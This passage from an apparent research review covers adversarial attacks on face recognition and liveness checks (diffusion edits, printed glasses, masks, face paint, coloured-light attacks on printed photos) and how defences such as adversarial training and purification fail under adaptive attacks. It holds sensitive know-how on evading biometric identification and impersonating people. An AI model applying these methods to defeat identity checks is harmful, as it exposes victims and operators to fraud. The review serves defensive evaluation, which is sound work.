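PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(255 / r), where r is the root-mean-square change per colour value. A PSNR of 27.15 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 11 levels, and 24.54 dB to about 15. An attack that changed every value by the full 8/255 budget would score 30.1 dB, so the diffusion attacks change the picture more than the usual budgets allow. TIP-IM changes it by about 5.6 levels, but its pictures look less like real photographs as measured by FID.

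*DiffAttack* scores worse than *Adv-TGD* on all three measures, which weakly supports dropping the mask. None of the measures shows whether people would notice the edit or still recognise the person.

#### Editing one's own face for privacy

Researchers have proposed much of this work as privacy protection. CLIP2Protect (2023) searches a GAN's latent space for makeup that fits a text description, and DiffProtect (2023) makes similar edits with a diffusion model. People would edit their photographs before posting them, so that a company collecting faces from the web could not link the pictures to them.

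The success rates in the first table measure impersonation, but privacy requires dodging, and an edited face can match both the target and the original person. *Adv-TGD* shows how easily the original identity returns. The success rate fell to 31.5% when a different blending method carried the source photograph's fine skin texture into the edited face.

### Between the printer and the camera

When an attacker has to stand in front of the camera instead of supplying an image file, further detail in the attack pattern is lost. Wang and colleagues describe a physical attack as moving from the virtual world to the real one and back. A printer cannot reproduce every colour, and fabric holds ink differently from paper. The camera then samples the pattern again at its own resolution, under varying angles, distances and light. Faint changes to single pixels rarely survive this process.

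The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker looks for a pattern that works on average over many simulated photographs. For dodging, the attacker chooses the pattern p that minimises

E[ s(t(x with p)) ], averaged over random transformations t

where x is the attacker's face and each t is a random mix of rotation, scaling, cropping, blur and lighting. At every step, the attacker draws several transformations, computes the loss for each, and follows the average. Croft and colleagues did the same with face detectors and resizing methods. The pattern loses some strength in the ideal picture and gains reliability in the others.

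Many attacks add two penalties, one for total variation and one for non-printability. Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so penalising it favours smooth patterns. For each colour in the pattern, the non-printability score multiplies the distances to all the colours the printer can produce. The product is zero if the colour is printable and grows as the colour moves away from all of them. Two of the attacks that Wang and colleagues review avoid printing by using ordinary stickers and optimising only where on the face to put them.

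Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* that EOT made their attack more reliable but required many more queries. The attack, AdvColor, looks for a colour of light that makes a liveness check accept a printed photograph. Without EOT's random transformations, the search took 76 queries on average, and the colour it found worked on 53% of randomly transformed versions of the picture. With them, the search took 24,315 queries and the colour worked on 87%. Four attacks that alter individual pixels, which Cao and colleagues adapted to the same task, failed completely once they had to work under the transformations.

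EOT optimises a pattern only for the variations that the attacker simulates. A flickering lamp, or a head turned further than in the simulation, can still make the attack fail.

### Glasses, hats, masks and makeup

Worn attacks began in 2016, when Sharif and colleagues optimised the colours printed on a pair of spectacle frames to make recognisers miss the wearer or take them for someone else. The attack required full knowledge of the model. Its combination of EOT, smoothness and printable colours became the template for later work, although Wang and colleagues note that the glasses did not work against the best recognisers of a few years later. Sharif's group then trained a GAN on pictures of real glasses. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide identity, explains that a network can learn from examples what looks inconspicuous, which is hard to define with a formula.

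AdvHat moved the pattern to a sticker on a hat, and other researchers printed it on fabric face masks. The part of the face an object covers affects which attacks it suits. A mask hides the nose and mouth, so it suits dodging, but it leaves little of the face to alter for impersonation. Glasses cover the eye region, a consistent reference point for recognisers, and the frames keep the same shape on different wearers, so one design can work for several people.

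Makeup attracts less attention. Guetta and colleagues designed a dodging attack that used a surrogate model to find the parts of a face that matter most for recognition. They applied ordinary-looking makeup to those parts in software, then had a makeup artist copy it by hand. ImU, an impersonation attack, uses makeup that includes lipstick. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that ImU needs photographs of both the wearer and the person being impersonated, and a new optimisation for each wearer.

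The AT3D attack changes the shape and texture of a digital face model, which the attacker can then print and wear as a 3D mask. According to Borsukiewicz and colleagues, the attack can get past both recognisers and liveness checks, but it requires special printing and the mask must fit the wearer's face closely.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. Wang and colleagues reviewed 40 papers and classed 26 as laboratory tests, in which researchers controlled the lighting, camera and distance, then gave the photographs to an open model or a commercial service. They classed only four as tests of complete systems, such as phone unlocking, in everyday conditions. Those four used makeup, a fabric mask, a sticker and a 3D mask.

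A more recent attack uses a phone as the accessory. In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), participants held a smartphone showing a personal pattern near their mouth while a commercial recognition camera tried to verify them. In successful trials, the camera still detected a face but could not confirm whose it was. Each participant was tested with five patterns, five times per pattern. The test used a real camera, but the participants were cooperating in a demonstration, and someone holding a bright screen to their mouth at a border gate would stand out.

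### Painted faces

Borsukiewicz and colleagues wanted a pattern that one person could paint on another with ordinary face paint, and that would work on any face. They described each pattern of stripes or chevrons by its colours, width and angle, and optimised only those values. They did not use EOT. A camera captures broad stripes with little loss, and in a separate check, small errors in colour, width or angle usually changed recognition accuracy by less than one percentage point, though the change was about four points for three of the ten recognisers.

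The researchers took 1,120 photographs of the 20 volunteers. Each volunteer posed in five positions at two distances, without paint and with each of three patterns. The patterns were a random one, the chevron design whose results appear earlier, and a stripe design limited to permitted colours. Volunteers who normally wear glasses posed with and without them.

| Pattern | Mean accuracy of ten recognisers | Lowest | Highest |
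|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Random | 94.9% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Optimised chevrons | 80.2% | 48.7% | 97.2% |
| Optimised stripes, limited colours | 82.8% | 62.1% | 96.8% |

The random pattern lowered the recognisers' performance by 4.6 points and the chevrons lowered it by 19.3, so roughly a quarter of the effect comes from having any paint on the face. Limiting the colours weakened the attack only slightly, which matters for applications such as military camouflage, where bright paint can't be used.

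Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformer-based recognisers withstand the paint much better than convolutional ones, the older type of image network. Their simulations support this, but on real faces the recogniser least affected by the chevrons was IResNet18, the smallest of three related convolutional networks, with an accuracy of 97.2%. The three transformers scored between 90.7% and 94.4%. The larger IResNet50 scored only 80.1%, so neither network type nor size predicts robustness well on real faces.

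The setting favoured the recognisers, since the researchers even tuned the match thresholds to the participants' unpainted photographs on the day. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that a search through millions of faces would be harder for the system, which would help the person in paint, but they did not test one. They also concede that covering the face would give simpler and stronger anonymity in most situations.

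### Light

Attacks that use light leave no object on the face. Early ones used lamps in a visor to emit near-infrared light, which people cannot see but some cameras can. Many newer cameras filter out infrared. Wang and colleagues also consider the method better suited to dodging than to impersonation, because points of light can hide a person's features but cannot easily imitate someone else's.

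A projector can imitate facial features, but people can see the projection. One attack hides it by alternating two patterns so fast that people see only their blend, while a camera with a short exposure can capture one of them. Another attack uses a flickering lamp. Many phone cameras read the image row by row, so the flicker darkens some rows and not others. Researchers have also used a robotic arm to move an ordinary lamp around the face until the shadows caused a recognition error. All of these attacks need equipment, and strong ambient light can wash out the pattern, so results from a dim laboratory may not hold outdoors.

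*Ghost Attack* (2026) intervenes between the face and the camera. It adapts Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion that uses a reflection to make a figure appear, so that the camera records a reflected image. In the paper's tests with 100 identities and five open-source recognisers, the attack could evade the recogniser, the liveness check and the software that detects morphed photographs at the same time.

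### Fooling the matcher and passing the liveness check

An attack that succeeds against the recogniser alone would not necessarily get an attacker past the whole system. Which parts of the system must fail depends on what is in front of the camera.

| Attack | What the camera records | What has to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Paint, or a pattern on a phone, to dodge | a live person | the matcher |
| Glasses or makeup, to impersonate | a live person | the matcher |
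| 3D mask, to impersonate | a person behind a false face | the liveness check and the matcher |
| Printed photograph in coloured light | a piece of paper | the liveness check |
| Generated image | nothing, because the attacker supplies a file | the matcher and any check on the file's origin |

A liveness check should accept a person in face paint, because the person is alive, and surveillance cameras often do not run such a check. A check may still reject an unusual face. When participants in the paint study could not unlock their phones, it was unclear which of the phone's checks had rejected them.

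AdvColor is the clearest example of an attack on the liveness check. The attacker holds up a printed photograph of the victim and shines a coloured lamp on it. The matcher correctly identifies the victim from the photograph. The liveness check should then reject the photograph, but under the right colour it classifies it as a live face. The image must also pass a separate model that checks its quality.

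Cao and colleagues had to choose only three numbers for each attack, the strengths of red, green and blue, and they found them using only the check's yes-or-no results. They tested the attack on CDCN++, a widely used liveness model, with pictures from a dataset of 50 people. Under normal light, 7% of the prints passed as live. In the attack's best arrangement of lamp, camera and print, 96% passed as live and 88% got through the whole system. One shade of purple, used on every print, fooled the liveness model 95% of the time when the camera faced the print directly and 60% when it was 30 degrees to the side.

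These are laboratory figures, and success rates against commercial products were much lower. Of 500 photographs taken under coloured light, 10.6% fooled one company's liveness check and 3.2% fooled another's. The products required the picture to include the area around the face, so the edge of the paper revealed some prints, and one product often rejected coloured light. The comparison puts the attack at a slight disadvantage, because the colours were random and not optimised for each product. But optimising them took thousands of queries in the laboratory, and the products limited how often the researchers could try.

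Cao and colleagues also surveyed 40 people working in industry, recruited through an online crowdworking platform. Of these, 78% thought that attacks without a pixel budget would do more harm than faint noise, and 98% thought they would be easier to carry out. The respondents had just read descriptions of the attacks, including AdvColor and its performance, so their answers are better evidence of a general worry about easy attacks than of how AdvColor ranks among them.

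### What this means for a defence

Developers often train and test a defence on pixel changes of at most 4/255 or 8/255. A purple lamp changes almost every pixel by more than that, and the typical changes that *Adv-TGD* makes are also above the limit. The defence's training did not cover such changes, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 does not predict how well it will work against them.

Cao and colleagues trained the liveness model with TRADES, a method that teaches a network to resist small perturbations. The model scored 0.87 on ordinary images, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but 0.50 when the test also included coloured images. Training on the coloured light itself raised this to 0.79, and the model then misjudged 19% of images in randomly chosen colours. But a new AdvColor search on the retrained model found colours that fooled it in 85% of cases.

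There is less evidence about the matcher. In 2025, Li and colleagues called defences against such attacks underexplored. *StyleAT* (2026) presents a defence designed for them and tests it against the BoundStyle attack and DiffPrivate, a diffusion attack meant to protect privacy. A learned prompt with results only for small pixel noise has not been tested against any of these attacks.

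## How well do the established defences of face recognition work?

Developers can train the recogniser to withstand attacks, clean each image before recognition, or use a separate detector to reject altered images. Researchers have tested all three defences on faces, so a learned prompt is only worth using if it protects better or requires fewer resources.

### Training on attacked faces

Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training data. Yang and colleagues, who tested nine defended recognisers as well as the 15 undefended ones, write it as one problem inside another:

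min over ω and W of the average over i of [ max over ‖ηᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + ηᵢ), yᵢ, W) ]

Here xᵢ is a training photograph, yᵢ is the person in it, and ηᵢ is a perturbation within the budget ε. The network f has weights ω, and W is the head that assigns training photographs to identities. The loss L is high when the head favours the wrong person. The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, and the developer's is the outer minimum. Training alternates between them:

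1. Attack each photograph in a batch with a few PGD steps against the current network, so that the loss rises.
2. Adjust the weights so that the loss on the attacked photographs falls.
3. Take the next batch and compute new attacks, because the network has changed.

After training, the developer discards the head and keeps the part that produces embeddings. The attacks used in training push a face away from one of the known identities, whereas a real attacker changes the face's similarity to a photograph of somebody the network has never seen. Developers therefore rely on the stability carrying over to new faces.

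*Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization* (2019) works on the embeddings directly by adding a loss term that compares three faces at a time. The term favours embeddings in which an attacked face stays closer, by some margin, to its own identity than to another person. Accuracy on unaltered faces fell slightly.

Yang and colleagues trained with a budget of 8/255 and nine attack steps per image. Each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so every training image takes about ten such passes instead of one. The table shows the median smallest budget, in colour levels out of 255, at which an iterated white-box attack succeeded on LFW.

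| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Budget to dodge | Budget to impersonate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (range of 15 recognisers) | 98.2–99.7% | 1.06–1.78 | 0.77–1.41 |
| Fewer colour levels | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.12 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 |
| Adversarial training with TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 |
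| Adversarial training with the ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 |

To fool an adversarially trained recogniser, an attacker must make changes about six times as large as those needed to fool the most resistant undefended one. But adversarial training also reduces accuracy to 91.3%, on a test where guessing would get half of the pairs right. The trained recogniser makes 87 errors in 1,000 pairs, compared with three to 18 for the undefended recognisers. A bank or a border agency could hardly accept so many errors.

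The protection also depends on the kind of budget. When Yang and colleagues limited the L2 size of the change and used Carlini and Wagner's stronger C&W attack, PGD training raised the median budget for dodging from at most 0.85 without a defence to 2.06. Random resizing reached 1.86 in the same test with almost no loss of accuracy, but its randomness may have hampered the attack, and an attacker can compensate for this with EOT.

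#### Attacks that the training did not include

Developers can also train networks to resist attacks that use worn objects. A method called DOA places a rectangle on each training face, fills it with an adversarial pattern, and trains the network to recognise the person anyway. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) retrained five recognisers this way and attacked them with simulated glasses, stickers and fabric face masks. Each recogniser had to identify a face as one of 100 known people.

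The retrained VGGFace network was still right more than 70% of the time against glasses and stickers, but it was very vulnerable to the masks. On FaceNet, by contrast, the mask attack's success rate fell from 100% to 24%, while glasses and stickers remained much more effective. The mask attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks. The mask pattern is a coarse grid of colours, whereas the networks had been trained with DOA on fine patterns inside a rectangle.

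Adversarial training seems to help little with ordinary changes to an image either. *OODFace* (2024), a benchmark of image corruptions and changes in appearance, includes ten recognisers defended by adversarial training or by transforming the input, and reports only limited gains from these defences.

### Cleaning the image first

Cleaning leaves the recogniser unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation from the image. The simplest methods compress or smooth the image. Others rebuild it with a network trained on unaltered images, and newer ones use diffusion models. Cleaning faces is difficult because the fine detail it removes may also distinguish one person from another. One remedy, described in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026), is to clean only the images that a detector has flagged, so that cleaning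 does not cause more false rejections of genuine users.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, argue that one fixed cleaning method cannot suit every perturbation, because attackers tailor each perturbation to one image. Their defence applies a different filter to each face.

The filter uses eigenvectors, which are patterns of variation computed from a large set of faces. Any grey-scale face is the average face plus a weighted sum of such patterns. The defence keeps some patterns and drops the rest:

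x_clean = m + E Eᵀ (x − m)

where m is the average face and the columns of E are the patterns it keeps. A small network examines the incoming image, compares what it finds with 128 stored noise patterns, and gives each of the 1,500 strongest eigenvectors a probability of being kept. During training, the system draws ten selections per image and scores them. A selection scores well if the cleaned face has nearly the same embedding as the original, looks similar and needs few eigenvectors. Training then makes the better selections more likely. Ren and colleagues call the selections "antibodies". By the end of training, a typical one has about 500 eigenvectors.

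They report equal error rates, the error rates at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. The perturbation's size was 4% of the image's, or roughly five colour levels per value in a picture of medium brightness. The last column uses TALFW, a public set of LFW photographs with a transfer attack already applied.

| Equal error rate on LFW | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | TALFW |
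|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.44% | 41.97% | 99.71% | 39.71% |
| Smoothing (total variation) | 2.95% | 19.94% | 96.62% | 30.90% |
| MagNet (rebuilds the image) | 1.51% | 7.86% | 46.04% | 22.50% |
| PIN (eigenvectors, not chosen per image) | 1.95% | 6.15% | 29.77% | 21.95% |
| Triplet adversarial training | 2.62% | 10.03% | 61.06% | 39.16% |
| Feature denoising with adversarial training | 0.93% | 20.33% | 31.29% | 40.33% |
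| Artificial immune system | 1.01% | 4.46% | 14.19% | 20.43% |

An error rate near 100% means the attack has reversed the order of the scores, so that the system rates pictures of different people as more similar than two pictures of one person. All the rates make the defences look somewhat better than they would in real use, because the threshold is set after the attack, but a real operator has to choose it beforehand.

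On TALFW, the adversarially trained recognisers did no better than the undefended one. Ren and colleagues suggest that such training fixes the latest weaknesses but reopens older ones, though they did not test this explanation. The strongest attack by Zhou and colleagues fooled adversarially trained recognisers in 59.0% of cases, which also suggests that these recognisers are vulnerable to transferred attacks.

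#### The attack that takes the defence into account

The figures in the PGD column are not directly comparable, because the attacker knows more about some defences than others. Ren and colleagues define an attack as a function of the image and the recogniser. With adversarial training, the recogniser is the whole defended system. With the immune system, the recogniser is only the ArcFace network behind the filter, so the attacker does not know that the filter exists.

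Ren and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack. They put a fixed filter with all 1,500 eigenvectors in front of ArcFace and computed the perturbation through both, so that it consists of patterns the defence might keep. The equal error rate rose from 14.19% to 38.68% under PGD and from 4.46% to 10.76% under FGSM. They point out that this is still better than most of the other defences in their comparison, but feature denoising with adversarial training had an equal error rate of 31.29% when the attacker had full access to it.

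Even the 38.68% figure may make the defence look better than it is. The fixed filter only approximates the real one, and the attack does not account for the network that selects the eigenvectors. An attacker could also try to make that network select poor ones.

The result against a decision-based attack is more convincing, because every query goes through the defence. After 10,000 dodging steps on LFW, the mean squared error between the altered picture and the original was still about 500 times as large with the defence as without it. A test with simulated forehead stickers is weaker evidence. The immune system resisted impersonation for 98.4% of 1,000 faces, but plain smoothing did so for 86.0%, which suggests that the stickers were fragile. The AAAI conference proceedings of March 2026 reprint only the abstract of the work by Ren and colleagues, with no new tests.

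### The 2025 competition

In 2025, Tremoço and colleagues ran a competition that compared defences built by others. In one track, detectors had to tell attacked images from clean ones. In the other, called resilience, recognisers had to keep working under attack.

Participants received clean photographs from CelebA and LFW and copies altered by ten attacks. Most were gradient attacks, including the iterated sign method and its variants with momentum or input diversity. The rest included C&W and an evolutionary search that needs no gradients. The organisers computed all ten attacks on their ArcFace surrogate.

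The private test set had 11,000 clean pairs of photographs of the quality used for visa applications, and 100,000 pairs showing different people. From these the organisers made 44,000 dodging attacks with four methods and 220,000 impersonation attacks with two:

- SI-FGSM, which averages gradients over several scaled copies of the image, for both goals.
- PI-FGSM, which applies its changes in small patches, for both goals.
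- Grid occlusion, which draws black lines across the face, for dodging only.
- Most significant bit, which corrupts the leading bits of the pixel values and leaves visible damage, for dodging only.

Tremoço and colleagues describe the four test attacks as unseen, but one of them, PI-FGSM, is also on the list of training attacks, so only three were new to the participants.

#### Detection

The organisers ranked the entries on each of four measures and added up the ranks. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

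| Entry | Attacks missed | Clean images flagged | F1 | AUC | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.9670 | 0.9995 | 7 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.8597 | 0.9992 | 12 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.9502 | 0.9888 | 12 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.8708 | 0.9967 | 13 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.4661 | 16 |

BioLab's winning detector is a small convolutional network that looks for fine-grained traces. The team trained it to identify which of the ten attacks had altered an image, then added up the scores for all ten to decide whether the image had been attacked. Team-Roma gave its network several processed versions of each picture, such as compressed and grey-scale copies. SaeidUCC's detector classified every image as clean.

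Grid occlusion was the hardest attack to detect. Team-Roma's AUC fell to 0.7730 on it, while the BioLab and Polish Samurai detectors stayed above 0.93.

The winner's false alarms would be a problem in practice, where attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 submitted images were attacks, BioLab-0 would catch nearly all of them but would also flag about 3,470 honest users. Team-Roma's third-placed detector would catch 91 of the attacks and flag about 430 honest users, so it might be the better choice for a bank.

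#### Resilience

The resilience score is (1 − equal error rate) × (1 − attack success rate), both measured under attack. Team-Roma won by blurring each image slightly and passing it to FaceNet. The team Gradient Ascent, which submitted two similar entries, restored the image with a transformer network and then used the IR-SE50 recogniser. SaeidUCC used adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD).

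| | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent-0 | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate, unaltered images | 4.11% | 12.90% | 39.24% |
| Success of grid occlusion (dodging) | 71.09% | 73.15% | 53.83% |
| Success of most significant bit (dodging) | 81.75% | 99.95% | 94.98% |
| Success of PI-FGSM (dodging) | 40.63% | 27.57% | 41.15% |
| Success of SI-FGSM (dodging) | 14.00% | 20.81% | 41.30% |
| Success of PI-FGSM (impersonation) | 19.84% | 13.87% | 46.82% |
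| Success of SI-FGSM (impersonation) | 6.10% | 10.86% | 47.08% |
| Overall score | 0.5123 | 0.4239 | 0.2393 |

Gradient Ascent's other entry scored 0.4193. Team-Roma started with a more accurate recogniser, which may help explain why its blur, surprisingly, beat a restoration network. Its FaceNet was trained on CASIA-WebFace, a large public set of faces, although the paper's abstract says that all models used only the data provided. FaceNet also differs considerably from ArcFace, the surrogate, and attacks were hard to transfer to it in earlier tests. Nobody entered FaceNet without the blur, so the results do not show how much the blur contributed.

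SaeidUCC's last place is weak evidence against adversarial training, because its recogniser was wrong on about 39% of unaltered pairs, which made it too inaccurate to be useful even without an attack. If the success rates include those errors, the two gradient attacks added only about two percentage points when used for dodging, so the recogniser was fairly stable.

Tremoço and colleagues conclude that dodging did more damage than impersonation for every team. But the two methods that SaeidUCC used for both goals did more damage when used for impersonation. The two most damaging attacks, unlike the rest, need no model and visibly spoil the picture. An image quality check might reject a face covered in black lines.

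The competition's main limitation is that the organisers fixed the attacks in advance, so nobody studied an entry and then attacked it. A Gaussian blur is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, so an attacker who knows about it can include it when computing the gradient. *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) describes a second competition in 2025 that tested detectors on physical and digital face attacks together.

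### Older benchmarks and their successors

*RobFR* (2020) measures how large a perturbation has to be to fool each recogniser, while *FACESEC* varies what the attacker knows. The clearest result in *FACESEC* is that knowing the network's architecture helps the attacker much more than knowing its training data. In Tong and colleagues' tests, a sticker attack on FaceNet succeeded 92% of the time when the attacker knew the architecture and 1% of the time when the attacker knew only the training data. This is a bad sign for any defence built on a well-known public network, as prompts usually are.

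The older benchmarks' figures for particular recognisers are now out of date. Newer transfer attacks are much stronger, and *FACESEC* tested only 100 photographs per system. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) covers nine recognisers, most of which the older benchmarks did not include, and eight kinds of change, including glasses, masks, lighting and pose. It provides 26,336 altered faces that anyone can run through a system, instead of attacking each recogniser separately. The scores correlated at 0.90 or more with those from PGD attacks on each system, and the test took about 0.3% of the time. It does not compare defences, so *RobFR* remains useful for studying the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

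A fixed set of test images can overstate a recogniser's robustness if the recogniser has been trained on them, as Zhang and Sun themselves showed. When they trained one recogniser on the public images, its score for adversarial glasses rose from 0 to 0.98. On a fresh version of the test, made with a different random seed, it scored 0.52. The training had made the recogniser more robust, but only about half as much as the public test indicated.

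### What official tests cover

NIST's large public evaluations do not measure resistance to adversarial perturbations. Tremoço and colleagues note that the FATE programme, which tests commercial face software, does not explicitly address adversarial machine learning. The closest part of the programme, which Ngan and colleagues reported in 2023, deals with presentation attacks. According to NIST, it covered 82 algorithms from 45 developers and nine types of attack, and included both impersonation and dodging.

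NIST's test covers passive liveness checks. It follows an international standard whose scope, as given in BSI's *Information technology biometric presentation attack detection testing and reporting*, is limited to attacks at the capture device. When NIST announced the test, Biometric Update's *NIST plans new biometrics test for presentation attack detection systems* reported that it would exclude image injection. The test therefore doesn't cover a perturbed file that an attacker uploads or feeds in through a virtual camera.

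Adversarial glasses or face paint would be within the standard's scope because the camera records them. But the test measures whether the software flags the attack, not whether the matcher still recognises the person. A product can do well on the test even if a change of two colour levels can fool its matcher.

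## How do attackers who know a defence beat it, and how soon?

The artificial immune system's error rate more than doubled once the attack took account of its filter. According to the testing guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a defence must withstand attacks that ignore it, but that is not enough. Most of the evidence on adaptive attacks comes from image classifiers, but the methods carry over to face recognition, where the attacker changes a similarity score instead of a class score.

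### Gradients that mislead the attack

PGD and similar attacks only work if the gradient points towards an error. A defence may stop them because small changes no longer cause errors, or because it spoils the gradient, so that the attack cannot find the harmful changes that still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls the second effect obfuscated gradients and traces it to three causes. Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Others transform the image at random, so the gradient from one run does not fit the next. A third group passes the image through many rounds of computation, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control as it is calculated backwards through them.

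Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack, although many steps should find at least as much.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows everything the other does and more.
- Random changes within the budget cause errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.
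- Some images survive even an unlimited budget, with which an attacker could replace the whole picture.

SABRE is a defence that cleans images before they reach a classifier. Its developers reported about 93% accuracy against attacks that can change each colour value by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini (2024) points out in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that such an attack can turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, so no classifier could do better than guessing.

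A defence that shows none of these five signs may still have obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to use the signs as a conclusive test, although the signs do not cover every case.

### How to attack the whole system

An attacker who has the code usually starts by including every step of the defence in the gradient calculation. If the defence adds a learned pattern, for example, the attacker adds the same pattern. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) recommends staying as close as possible to plain gradient descent on the full defence and adding complications only when that fails.

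For steps without a usable gradient, Athalye and colleagues introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but on the way back replaces the awkward step with a smooth one that behaves similarly. Many cleaning steps change the image only slightly, so the simplest replacement is a step that does nothing. If g is the cleaning step and f the network behind it, the attacker uses

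∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), computed at z = g(x)

Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still makes progress.

If a defence is randomised, the attacker uses EOT to average the gradient over many runs, as for printed patterns. If it runs a long loop of computation, the attacker can restrict the search to images that the loop would leave unchanged, and then skip the loop when computing the gradient.

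A detector adds a second condition, because the altered image must also look clean to the detector. If d is the detector's suspicion score, a dodging attacker can minimise

s(x′) + λ · d(x′)

where λ sets how much the detector counts. Tramèr and colleagues advise against extra terms where an attacker can do without them, and found another method effective against many detectors. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of somebody else and alters their own until an inner layer of the network produces nearly the same numbers for both. A detector that works from those numbers then has little to go on.

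#### A small example

Suppose a developer protects Anna's passport check by rounding every colour value to one of eight evenly spaced levels, 36.4 steps apart on the scale from 0 to 255. A tiny change to a colour value almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero everywhere. PGD moves each value according to the sign of its gradient, so it never changes the photograph. The developer records an attack success rate of 0%.

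An attacker who knows about the rounding leaves it out when computing the gradient and puts it back to test the result. With the earlier budget of 4/255, a value reaches a new level only if it lies within four steps of a boundary on the right side. If the values are spread evenly between levels, this is true of about 11% of them, or 4,130 of the 37,632. But each of these jumps by a whole level, which is 1/7 of the full range. With the same mean gradient as before, the similarity falls by about

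4,130 × 1/7 × 0.00054 ≈ 0.32

This is the same amount as without the defence, because rounding cancels most of the changes but magnifies the rest enough to compensate. The estimate is rough, since the linear formula is less reliable for such large jumps.

The third version of SABRE had almost the same flaw. It rounded the input of its cleaning network to eight levels and appeared to keep 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The SABRE paper's budget for this dataset was 8/255. When Carlini computed the attack with the rounding line of code disabled, then restored it for the test, accuracy fell to 0%.

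BPDA can also weaken an attack. SABRE's original test code applied it to a cleaning step that already had a good gradient, replacing that gradient with a worse one. When Carlini removed BPDA, SABRE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 again fell to 0%.

### Why AutoAttack does not replace a tailored attack

Many developers test with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and differ in their loss function. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's output scores. A defence fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

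AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so developers cannot weaken the test by choosing poor settings, and results for different models are comparable. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended models. It also gives the lowest accuracy to which any known attack has reduced each model, which can be lower than the AutoAttack result.

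AutoAttack also does not adapt to a defence, because its settings are fixed. Carlini notes that its creators describe it as a complement to adaptive attacks. RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation for each image, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*.

A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere shows how large the difference can be. It makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and classifies them from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax then combines the layers' answers and limits the influence of any one layer. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked it on 100 images from CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

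| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more averaging, tuned steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

All the techniques were already known, and replacing CrossMax made the largest difference. The attackers computed the perturbation on the simplified model and then tested it on the real one, much as an attacker uses a surrogate.

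Before building this attack, Zhang and colleagues checked the original test by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial version nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of the images, which showed that the attack was too weak.

The first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues overstated the damage because a programming error allowed perturbations ten times as large as the budget. One of the defence's developers found the error. The attackers checked the corrected PGD attack by saving the altered images and testing them against the original defence with a separate program.

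### The record since 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018, whose developers all claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Within the budgets the developers had chosen, the team's new attacks defeated six of these completely, reducing accuracy to 9% or less, and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defences without obfuscated gradients, still had 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255.

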